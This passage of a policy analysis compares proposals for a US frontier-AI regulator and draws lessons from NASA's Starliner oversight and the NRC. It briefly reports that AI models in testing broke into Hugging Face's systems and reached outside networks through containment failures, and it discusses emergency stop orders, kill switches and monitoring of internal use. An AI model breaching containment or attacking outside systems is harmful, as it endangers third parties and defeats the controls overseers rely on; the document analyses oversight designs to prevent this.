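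Under the main option, a government agency could act if the developer failed to complete or publish the required reports and evaluations, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the result, or lacked enough time or access. It could also act if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. In any of these cases, the agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

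Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to go to court for any of these remedies, and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of risk. Under the second restriction, government scientists who thought a model was dangerous could act only if the developer or the evaluator had reached the same conclusion, or if somebody had broken the procedure. The evaluator would in effect decide how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

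The restraint is useful because an agency that can block any model it dislikes can also punish a company for political reasons. The export-control order against Anthropic shows that this worry is realistic, but a new law would not remove the export-control power unless Congress limited that too. A regulator that is never allowed to rely on its own scientists also has little reason to hire good ones. Anthropic also suggests that the agency should hold equally capable models to the same standards, and that developers should be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court. Those two rules would guard against favouritism with fewer drawbacks.

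### Binding at once or after a trial

Hassabis would eventually go further than either company by requiring a model to pass the Standards Body's assessment before anyone could deploy it in the American market. At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, for up to 30 days before release. He writes that formal requirements could quickly follow once the assessment had proved "effective and robust".

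A voluntary trial period would limit the harm from bad tests. The Standards Body would set benchmark scores that define a frontier model, replace old tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Some of those tests would be bad. During the trial a bad test would only waste some time, but once tests had legal force it could keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one be certified.

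Amodei has made a similar argument from experience. He writes that under Anthropic's own safety policy, most of the compliance work tended to go to requirements that mattered little, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A company can rewrite its policy much faster than Congress can rewrite a statute. He therefore supported only disclosure rules in 2023 and 2024. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, and points to the effect of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on cybersecurity.

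Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the trial in his plan had succeeded, or by when. Developers who preferred the voluntary version could always find another flaw in the tests. OpenAI's plan has a similar gap, since its mandatory evaluations would begin only when CAISSI was ready. Congress could close both gaps by setting a legal date for the review to become compulsory unless the body reported, with evidence, that its tests did not yet work.

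Anthropic would start sooner, requiring developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. ARI would have government examiners inspect every covered developer from the outset, because it sees no healthy market of private evaluators.

Khanna would reverse the order and prohibit first. His planned bill, reported on 29 September (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*), would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed. The campaign group ControlAI also wants developers to need permission first, through a licence from a regulator. According to Gadinis, Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place. Under a ban of this kind, delay would hurt the companies, so they would want the regulator to be ready as soon as possible. But the ban would be very harmful if the regulator never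 became ready, and legislators would have to decide which of the companies' current uses of AI in research count as self-improvement.

Congress seems unlikely to pass any such ban soon. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that he hoped any limits on AI would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. In early December, Khanna repeated his call for a global pause on self-improving AI, with compulsory audits and kill switches, but conceded that a comprehensive treaty would not happen soon under President Trump, as EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reported. Not all Republicans agree with Johnson. Gadinis writes that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office with the power to block a model's release.

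### A public agency or a private board

The Treasury has considered something close to Hassabis's plan. In July, Eastland and Cook's *US considers Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which would have given the AI industry and Wall Street a larger part in setting safety standards. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's version. That month the Council on Foreign Relations also thought the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a regulator, and its *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* stressed that the regulator's design would decide whether it worked. By September, according to Gadinis, the Treasury's proposed body would report to a Treasury official instead. The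 administration has since signed the voluntary White House Accord, and there is no public sign that it has adopted the Treasury plan.

The practical case for a private body is based on money and speed. Hassabis argues that testing at this scale needs world-class staff and a lot of computing power, and that industry would probably have to provide most of the funding.

Gadinis gives a different reason, the president's control over regulators. He writes that since a Supreme Court decision in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so the president could dismiss the head of an AI regulator at will. He thinks the developers already have most of the parts of a good system, including published safety policies and tests by outsiders before release, but they lack a standard written by someone else and auditors who check whether each developer has met it.

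His model is the international accounting board. The accounting profession founded its predecessor in 1973, and for about 25 years it was a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless the body changed. In 2001 the board separated from the industry that paid for it. Its members began working full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use its standards.

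This history supports Gadinis's claim that a private board can become independent, but it also raises a problem for him. Accountants gave up control because a government agency withheld something they wanted. An AI standards board would need similar pressure, and by his own argument any federal agency applying it would answer to the president. State or foreign regulators could supply some of the pressure, but AI companies would still have to give up control much faster than the accountants, who took 28 years.

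Sunstein accepts that the courts would probably not allow a fully independent commission, but he still prefers a public one. He proposes five members, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view than a single head. If the law could not protect them from dismissal, the president might publicly promise not to remove them without good cause. Sunstein thinks this promise could matter even though nobody could enforce it. The commission would be able to investigate companies, demand reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats.

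He also suggests that the commission should generally have to weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules. This requirement is normal for American regulators, but it conflicts with red lines, which rule out such weighing. A developer could challenge a red line in court by arguing that the commission had underestimated the economic value of the model it blocked. Congress could avoid this by naming the forbidden outcomes in the statute and having the commission weigh costs only when choosing among ways to prevent them.

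ARI also allows private examiners. An accredited firm could eventually check, under government supervision, whether a developer has followed its published safety policy, but only the government could ever decide whether that policy is strict enough. Private examiners would have no part in making the rules. The regulator would revise its minimum standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on what the best developers had shown to be possible, and could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. If one company proved that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of the others in the next cycle.

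The bipartisan Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, would also use private auditors, but without ARI's public standard for what is safe enough. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says the bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISSI and put it in charge of a system of independent verifiers. Developers would have to publish their safety policies and test results and submit to licensed auditors, but they would not need government approval before release, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

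The argument over public and private bodies is therefore mostly about who sets the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI expect private organisations to do some of the testing, and ARI would allow it if enough competent private examiners emerged. Hassabis and Gadinis would also let a private board decide what counts as a pass. That decision determines how much risk the public bears, so voters need to be able to remove whoever makes it, at least indirectly. The tests could come from whoever is best at building them.

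### Training and internal use

Neither OpenAI's pre-release evaluation nor Hassabis's 30-day review would have applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. OpenAI's proposal would also require periodic outside assessments of how companies use and monitor their most capable models internally, with the results sent to CAISSI. Those assessments might have revealed that OpenAI was not monitoring every training run in which models used tools, but CAISSI could only have passed the information to policymakers.

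Hassabis briefly mentions a stronger measure, a slowdown in development that the Standards Body could coordinate among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. He does not say whether a developer could refuse. Anthropic would have developers report every six months on their models' risks, including those of any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell, but the remedies it lists mostly concern deployment.

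ARI is much more explicit. It counts a company's internal use of a model as deployment, so the same standards would apply to use by customers and by the developer's own researchers. Developers would also have to state in their safety policies the conditions under which they would stop training. If the regulator and a developer disagreed whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they settled the dispute. OpenAI's rule, by contrast, lets the release go ahead if a deadline is missed.

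ARI's emergency power covers dangers that the standards did not foresee. The holder of a senior office named in the law could order a developer to stop training a model, stop using it internally, or withdraw it from the public. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent.

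An order like this could stop a break-in in progress if the government knew about it. ARI therefore relies on examiners inside the companies, incident reports and whistleblowers to alert the government. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research, including how much computing power they gave to autonomous work and what share of the results a person had checked. They would have four business days to report a major change. These reports would help show whether AI systems were starting to speed up their own development, which only the companies can see now.

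The power would be harder to use against a model that has only become capable of attacking computers than against one that is already doing so, because evidence of imminent harm would be harder to produce. A court might refuse to extend an order against a model still in training that had not yet done anything, even if the regulator's scientists were right to be alarmed. For that case ARI depends on its ordinary standards, which would need a clear threshold for stopping training. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so a regulator that did badly would not continue by default.

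Khanna's version relies less on courts. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report to the new agency. The law would also punish anyone who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logs or containment systems. Criminal liability for individuals could change behaviour inside a company more than a fine would, since the company pays the fine. It could also make engineers reluctant to repair a faulty safeguard, unless the offence required intent.

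### An international body for containment

The scientists' letter of 13 October deals only with containment, which means restricting what an AI system can reach and do from the computers it runs on. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports 406 signatories from 34 countries. The signatories want developers first to cut models capable of cyberattacks off from all outside networks, then to agree on safe ways to connect them, because models need some connections to be useful. An international body would set the standards. Developers would have to report containment failures to it, and it would eventually publish them.

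This plan is narrower than the others and in some ways more practical. An inspector can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet without determining how dangerous the model on it is. The signatories do not rely on models behaving as their developers intended. They blame people as well as machines for the summer's incidents. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter's description of some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

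Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens humanity's existence. This objection is weaker against this letter than against most others, because containment standards address engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, gave a different reason for doubt a few days before the letter appeared, saying that the AI Act was already sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

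The larger difficulty is that the body would have no legal power over any developer until governments acted, although the signatories would develop it in consultation with them. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, a signatory, compares the proposal to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He points out that countries can share incident reports without adopting the same regulations. A registry could therefore begin before any treaty on limits, provided governments required their own companies to report.

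Some companies and governments seem interested in something broader. Altman has proposed an international forum on AI, and OpenAI's blueprint relies on the existing network of government AI safety institutes to develop shared tests. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his G7 counterparts discussed a technology stability board that would assess models. But the American government can obstruct all of these. CNA reports that the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving UK AISI early access to their models until two days before the letter appeared. Without Washington's consent, an international body would struggle to get access to the most important models.

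### Whether a regulator would entrench the largest companies

Critics on the right, and some in government, think that any strong regulator would protect the companies it was supposed to control. Bessent told a congressional committee that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*. He wanted more open models instead. Townhall's *Ro Khanna Says You Can’t Trust Tech Billionaires* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative website, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have the lawyers, engineers and lobbyists to cope with complicated rules and to shape them, which a new competitor lacks. Rules that look strict could therefore benefit the firms already at the top.

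One worry is that small companies could not afford to comply. The usual reply is that the rules would not apply to them. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. ARI's would set the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations and cover only developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Hassabis would exempt any model that scored below the frontier on the Standards Body's benchmarks, whoever built it.

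These exemptions would treat the same company differently. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, spends $300 million on research in a year, half of it on training, and earns $50 million. Anthropic's rules would exempt it because it is too small, and ARI's would exempt it because it used too little computing power. Hassabis's rules would cover it if its model matched the leaders on the benchmarks. It would then face the same review as Google, even though a month's delay might matter far more to the start-up.

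Any threshold involves this choice. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous from a small company as from a large one, but an exemption based on revenue leaves the small company's model unregulated. Both Anthropic and ARI accept that computing power is an imperfect guide and that regulators may need to define coverage by capability instead. As they do so, the exemption for small companies will shrink. It would be fairer to protect a start-up with a dangerous model by paying for its evaluation and testing the model promptly than by letting it skip the test.

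Khan calls the evaluation a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the leading group. She writes that whether it kept anyone out would depend on where the threshold was and who paid, and OpenAI specifies neither. For a company already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, the wait may be a bigger obstacle than the price of the tests. A legal deadline for the evaluation would help, and so would letting later versions of a model skip a full review if they were not much more capable.

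The second worry is that the regulated companies will influence the rules, and exempting small companies does not address it. If only five companies are subject to the rules, those five will be the ones taking part when the regulator revises them. Khan warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill. Hassabis would at first develop the tests in consultation with the leading developers, who could favour the kinds of safeguards they already had. The open-source representatives he proposes for the board might notice, but they would need their own technical staff to prove it.

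Townhall proposes instead that rival companies scrutinise each other under the White House Accord, which Musk described as "grading each other's homework". Competitors have the skill to find each other's mistakes and good reasons to publicise them. But they also share an interest in keeping the standard low, and all of them would benefit from a rule that newcomers found hard to meet. Letting six large companies police one another has the same entrenchment problem, and smaller companies would have no public body to complain to or take to court.

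## NASA as a model

Designers of an AI regulator usually start from an existing agency. Amodei chose the FAA and Hassabis chose FINRA. Hatheway compares AI companies with drug makers, which must run clinical trials under Food and Drug Administration rules. Belfield (2025) draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. No prominent proposal copies NASA, and people who mention it in this debate could mean different things.

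People who cite NASA as a model might want a government agency with enough engineers of its own to check a company's work. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* comes close to this, arguing that the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, should concentrate on evaluating the latest models and how well developers have reduced specific risks. Or they might want a public mission, in which the government directs the technology's development. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes something like this, although its model is the atomic bomb programme. The government would compel the leaders of the top AI companies to cooperate in a joint venture under public officials, and would get its own platform for training advanced models.

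NASA's power over the companies that build its spacecraft is more relevant to red lines than either idea. NASA has used that power to impose a numerical safety limit and to overrule a company that thought its spacecraft was safe.

### A customer with no power to license

NASA decides what is safe enough for its own missions. It builds some spacecraft, buys rides on others, and certifies the ones that carry its astronauts. The FAA, not NASA, licenses commercial launches, mainly to protect people who are not on board. Since 2004, Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating passenger safety.

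A company that wants to fly private customers around the Earth needs a launch licence from the FAA but not a certificate from NASA. Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, made two such flights on SpaceX's Crew Dragon, in 2021 and 2024, before he took the job.

NASA controls a company through its contract with that company. In September 2026 NASA and Boeing agreed to further flights of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft. Texas Public Radio's *NASA and Boeing are moving forward with a Starliner launch* (2026) quotes Dana Weigel, the NASA manager responsible, on how she could hold the company back: "They can't spend money, and I don't make payments until I authorize them." An AI agency with only this kind of power could refuse to buy a dangerous model, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

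### The 1 in 270 limit

After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had to buy its astronauts seats on Russian spacecraft. It set up the Commercial Crew Program to end this dependence, and in 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX. Each company would design, own and operate its spacecraft, and NASA would buy rides to the International Space Station. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), a review by Congress's auditors, explains that NASA wrote performance and safety requirements but left design decisions to the companies. The companies had to send NASA evidence that they met each requirement.

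One requirement limited the chance of an accident that killed or permanently disabled a crew member to 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission to the station, including launch and re-entry, according to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reported that the shuttle's figure was 1 in 90 when it retired, so NASA was asking for a spacecraft three times as safe.

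To estimate a number like this, engineers model the ways a crew could die, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the estimates. Nobody can check the result by counting accidents, because there are too few flights. NASA had ordered six regular missions from each company, and a spacecraft as dangerous as the shuttle would have about a 94% chance of completing all six without losing anyone.

The estimated risk depends on what the engineers include in the calculation. For these two spacecraft, debris hitting the vehicle in orbit contributed the most. In 2014, after setting the limit, NASA updated its debris model, which made the limit harder to meet. The engineers also had to decide whether to lower the estimate by counting precautions taken during the flight, such as using the station's cameras to look for damage.

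GAO found that people across NASA were making these choices differently. The agency's final certification review would require 1 in 150, using the new debris model and counting the precautions. The programme office would require 1 in 270, using the old model without counting the precautions. Its chief safety officer planned to use 1 in 200, with the new model and without counting the precautions. The contracting officer believed that SpaceX's contract called for the new model and Boeing's for the old one. Boeing could therefore have met the limit of 1 in 270 but failed the apparently looser limit of 1 in 150.

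A limit for AI could go wrong in the same way. Two offices that apply the same percentage limit to the same model may reach opposite verdicts if only one of them gives the model good software tools and many attempts. Whoever sets the limit also has to specify the test conditions.

People at NASA also disagreed about what the limit was for. A 2011 safety memo said that exceeding the agency's threshold would trigger a review of whether to end the programme. The programme's manager thought the figure worked best as a design tool, and it did lead both companies to improve their designs by adding shielding against debris. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, warned against treating the figure as an absolute measure of the risk in flight. SpaceNews reported that the first astronauts to fly on Crew Dragon thought no single number could capture the risk.

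According to GAO's later updates, the programme eventually recorded that both companies had met the 1 in 270 requirement, Boeing in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020. NASA certified SpaceX's system in November 2020 but has yet to certify Boeing's.

### Starliner's return without its crew

Starliner carried astronauts for the first time on 5 June 2024, almost five years after it passed the 1 in 270 test. NASA needed to complete this test flight before it could certify the spacecraft. The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, expected to be away for about eight days.

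As they approached the station, helium leaked from the propulsion system and five thrusters failed. The spacecraft could no longer move forward, and at one point Wilmore had to fly it by hand. The crew and controllers got four of the thrusters working again, and the spacecraft docked.

NASA and Boeing then spent more than two months working out whether Starliner could safely bring the crew home. Boeing insisted it could. The company had tested thrusters in space and on the ground and built a model to predict how they would degrade during the rest of the flight. NASA's engineers found limitations in the model and did not trust it enough to put people on board.

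On 24 August, NASA (2024) announced that Starliner would return without its crew. It said the remaining uncertainty and the lack of agreement among its experts did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. NASA had not shown that the spacecraft would fail, and its rules did not require it to. The decision was unanimous, which surprised Wayne Hale, a former shuttle programme manager quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty, Still Confident in Boeing*.

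Starliner's intact landing in September did not show that Boeing had been right, because another thruster, this time in the crew module, failed on the way down and left the spacecraft with no backup. Investigators later concluded that losing the remaining thruster would have killed anyone on board. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

NASA set up an independent team to investigate and published the team's 312-page report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes three root causes, two of them NASA's. In the programme's early years, NASA took a "hands-off approach" and failed to gather enough data and knowledge about the spacecraft. It also wanted two working suppliers so much that it accepted too much risk. The third cause was Boeing's poor systems engineering, which left the thrusters operating outside their qualified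 range.

Tests had pointed to overheating thrusters even before Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. Isaacman said investigators after those flights often stopped before finding a cause or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. NASA then agreed to fly a crew without solving it. A calculated risk of 1 in 270 offered little protection because the people using it had not understood how the thrusters behaved.

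The investigators interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing made decisions. Officially, Boeing had to prove the spacecraft safe, but some interviewees felt that they had to prove it unsafe. Others described managers who presented data so optimistically that it sounded like lobbying. One interviewee said that arguing the other side felt like "pushing a rock uphill".

NASA admitted that its desire to have two suppliers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. In a letter quoted in *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), Isaacman wrote that the agency's "limited-touch" approach had left it without the knowledge to certify a spacecraft confidently. He had already told staff that NASA relied too heavily on outside engineers and that he wanted to rebuild its own workforce. Boeing replied that it had made substantial progress on the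 technical problems and changed its culture.

In June 2026, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* reported similar problems. It found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. NASA had a limited contractual right to Boeing's flight simulator training data but never used that right, so it did not fully analyse the failures that occurred in simulation. It then took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. The inspector general also questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorised flights too early, which weakens Weigel's point about payment as a means of control.

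NASA was right to refuse to bring the crew home on Starliner, and Boeing could not have made that decision alone. But NASA's earlier decision to approve the launch was much weaker. An AI body could make the same mistake by treating frontier developers' long experience with their own models as evidence of safety.

NASA now plans to fly Starliner without a crew in December 2026 or January 2027. CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight* reports that a crewed flight could follow in mid-2028 if the uncrewed flight goes well.

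### How NASA rebuilt its safety checks

NASA had made mistakes of this kind before, and fourteen astronauts had died. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew it. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' objections. It recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator.

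In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth. Foam from its fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Engineers had wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

According to GAO's summary, the board that investigated the Columbia accident found that dissenting opinions had trouble reaching the top and that some people held two roles with conflicting interests. It also found that safety staff worked inside the programme they were overseeing and risked becoming too familiar with it. The board called for an independent technical engineering authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

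NASA has three technical authorities, covering engineering, safety and crew health. In 2003 it created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests and analyses on hard problems. Congress established the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a 1967 fire killed three Apollo astronauts. The table compares the independence and power of these bodies.

| Body | Reports to | Who pays | Can it stop a flight? |
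|---|---|---|---|
| Technical authorities | The chief engineer, the chief of safety or the chief medical officer, partly through the directors of NASA's centres | NASA, from outside the programme's own budget | They can withhold agreement, which sends the dispute up the hierarchy, as far as the administrator if necessary |
| NASA Engineering and Safety Center | The chief engineer | NASA headquarters | No, it gives technical advice |
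| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | The administrator and Congress | NASA | No, it gives advice and publishes it |

The administrator appoints the panel's members and can overrule all of these bodies to go ahead with a launch. They are independent of the managers who run a project, but not of NASA. They mainly help by getting an engineer's objection to someone senior who is not responsible for the launch date.

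Even this limited independence can weaken. In 2018, fifteen years after Columbia, GAO found that one person was both the Commercial Crew Program's safety manager and its safety technical authority. As manager he set safety priorities within the programme's budget and schedule, and as technical authority he checked the result. He would have had to endorse the certification once in each role. NASA officials replied that his performance reviews and his reporting line as technical authority were outside the programme, and that combining the jobs saved money and used his knowledge. But NASA's safety chief acknowledged an inherent conflict. In July 2018, NASA approved a policy separating the jobs, and it gave them to two people.

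That change came six years before Starliner's crewed flight and did not prevent the later failures. People who are free to object still need data to support their objections and managers who will listen. A separate budget and reporting line would be a sensible minimum for an AI body, but its scientists would also need their own access to the model.

The advisory panel shows what a body can do with publicity alone. Before the first test flights, it called the loss-of-crew estimate the programme's most important safety concern, and Congress took an interest in the figure. In December 2025, it criticised NASA for not promptly classifying the Starliner flight as a mishap or a close call. Prompt classification would have made clear who had authority to decide about the crew's return. Both warnings were useful, but the second came more than a year after that decision. A purely advisory panel for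 AI would be cheap and easy to create, but a developer in a hurry could ignore it.

### A reporting system for pilots

NASA also runs a safety programme in which it is neither a builder nor a customer. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided the hill. That crew's airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane later crashed.

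The FAA first tried to collect reports of near misses itself. Pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA manages it.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove anything that would identify the person, then share the lessons with the FAA and the industry. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people. It also generally waives a fine or suspension for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and has a clean recent record. Accidents and crimes are exceptions, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

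This arrangement would suit AI developers' staff well. An engineer who had misconfigured a test and seen a model reach an outside network might be more willing to tell a neutral body than a regulator that could fine the company. After enough such reports, the neutral body could warn every developer about that kind of mistake. The incidents of summer 2026 involved similar containment failures at more than one company, so developers could have learned from shared reports.

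Anonymity would be harder to protect, though. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of an unusual failure could reveal both the company and the team. The neutral body might have to delay some reports or combine several into one. The law would also have to override confidentiality agreements and protect people from being punished by their employers for reporting, since an AI engineer may fear dismissal more than a government penalty.

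The system could not replace compulsory reporting either. Pilots choose what to report, so their reports help reveal hazards but are a poor guide to how often those hazards occur. A developer should still have to tell the regulator about a serious breach, just as an airline cannot report a crash only through the confidential system. The waiver should cover individuals who made honest mistakes, but not the company that employs them.

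### What an AI body could copy

NASA's technical authority would be fairly easy to transfer to an AI body because it doesn't depend on buying anything from the developer. The body could give a senior scientist the right to refuse a certificate, a budget that the officials responsible for deadlines do not control, and direct access to the head of the body. It could also require anyone who overruled the scientist to give written reasons.

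An AI body could also place the burden of proof on developers, but only if Congress put it in law. NASA can require a company to show that its spacecraft is safe because the company wants NASA's business. An AI developer with plenty of other customers has no such reason to cooperate. For the same reason, an AI body would need a legal right to the kind of data NASA obtains by contract. It would also have to use that right, since NASA failed to use its contractual right to Boeing's simulator data.

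Delay would harm an AI developer more than it harmed NASA in 2024. Wilmore and Williams could stay on the station while NASA studied the thrusters, and they could return on Crew Dragon instead. A developer that waits two months to release a model may lose its lead to a rival. An AI body would therefore face more pressure to decide quickly, and it would need to settle in advance what happens if it misses a deadline.

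NASA's incentives are harder to reproduce. The astronauts at risk work for NASA, and if they die, its leaders have to answer for it. An AI model's victims may have no connection with the developer, the regulator or the model's users. Legislators cannot make the members of an AI body care about those victims as a customer like NASA cares about its own people, but they can require the body to publish its decisions and answer for them in Congress.

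Being the customer also harmed NASA. It needed spacecraft, preferably from two suppliers, and this made some of its managers advocates for Starliner. An agency that wants to use a frontier model could be similarly tempted to favor it when judging its safety. The NSA already sets the government's threshold for cyberattack ability, and it has obvious uses for models that are good at breaking into computers. A body that neither buys frontier models nor has to promote the American AI industry would be better placed to reject one.

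## Nuclear, aviation and financial regulators as models

In 1975 Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion by moving safety oversight from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The promotion soon went to the Department of Energy. The NRC can stop a company from operating even if the company sells nothing to the government. The FAA and FINRA, the models that Amodei and Hassabis prefer, also have this power, but NASA does not.

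The three regulators differ mainly in who does the checking. The NRC's own staff do most of it. The FAA hands much of it to employees of the aircraft manufacturers, and FINRA is a private organisation that brokers pay for.

### How the NRC checks a reactor

Five commissioners run the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. They vote on the regulations that every reactor must meet, such as limits on radiation doses. They have also adopted numerical goals for the risk to people living nearby. A company needs the NRC's permission to build a reactor and to run it. The company must show that its design complies, and the NRC's engineers examine the evidence. People who object can contest the licence at a hearing.

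The checking continues once the plant is running. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that two NRC inspectors typically work permanently at each plant. The United States has a little over 50 nuclear plants, so only about 100 people do this job. Other inspectors visit during the year to check that valves close, pumps work and emergency equipment has power. One NRC employee told Nilsen, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." Resident inspectors are the closest thing in these industries to the embedded evaluators now working at OpenAI, but the inspectors work for the regulator and can rely on its legal powers.

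The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, gives a further opinion. Congress wrote the committee into law in 1957, so neither the applicant nor the NRC can skip the reviews the law requires. Its advice does not bind the commissioners. But its members are not responsible for finishing reviews on time, and they examine individual reactors, whereas NASA's advisory panel mostly does not examine individual spacecraft.

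The NRC had 2,957 employees in July 2024, or about 30 per operating reactor. Few regulators have had as many staff for each machine they oversee, even allowing for the NRC's lawyers and administrators and its work regulating nuclear fuel and medical uses of radiation.

The NRC still made serious mistakes. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for a planned stoppage. Although the NRC had the engineers, inspectors and legal power to insist on the earlier date, it let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

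### The charge that the NRC stifled nuclear power

Critics think the NRC has more often been too cautious. President Trump argued this in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register). Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for charging applicants by the hour, which meant it earned more from slower reviews, and for trying to protect people from very remote risks without considering the drawbacks of having less nuclear power.

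The best evidence for the charge is how much faster the NRC has become under pressure. In September 2026, with hundreds fewer employees, it approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after 14 months. The earlier estimate for the same permission was 36 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a blog post that defends the changes. If the review was as thorough as the old ones, much of the earlier waiting was unnecessary. But nobody can confirm that it was until the reactor has run for years, because a flaw the review missed would not be apparent at approval.

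The evidence that the NRC was the main obstacle is weaker. Utilities ordered almost no reactors for nearly three decades after 1978, so the NRC had few new ones to approve. In 2007 it expected at least 20 applications for 29 reactors, and by 2010 it had grown to about 4,000 staff to handle them. Most of the applications never led to a finished reactor. The two reactors that were completed, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took nearly four years to license and then more than eleven years to bring into service. The licensing time understates the NRC's effect, since its rules also make construction more expensive. But *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) quotes safety advocates who mainly blame cheap natural gas and a shortage of finance, and the history of Vogtle fits that explanation at least as well as Trump's.

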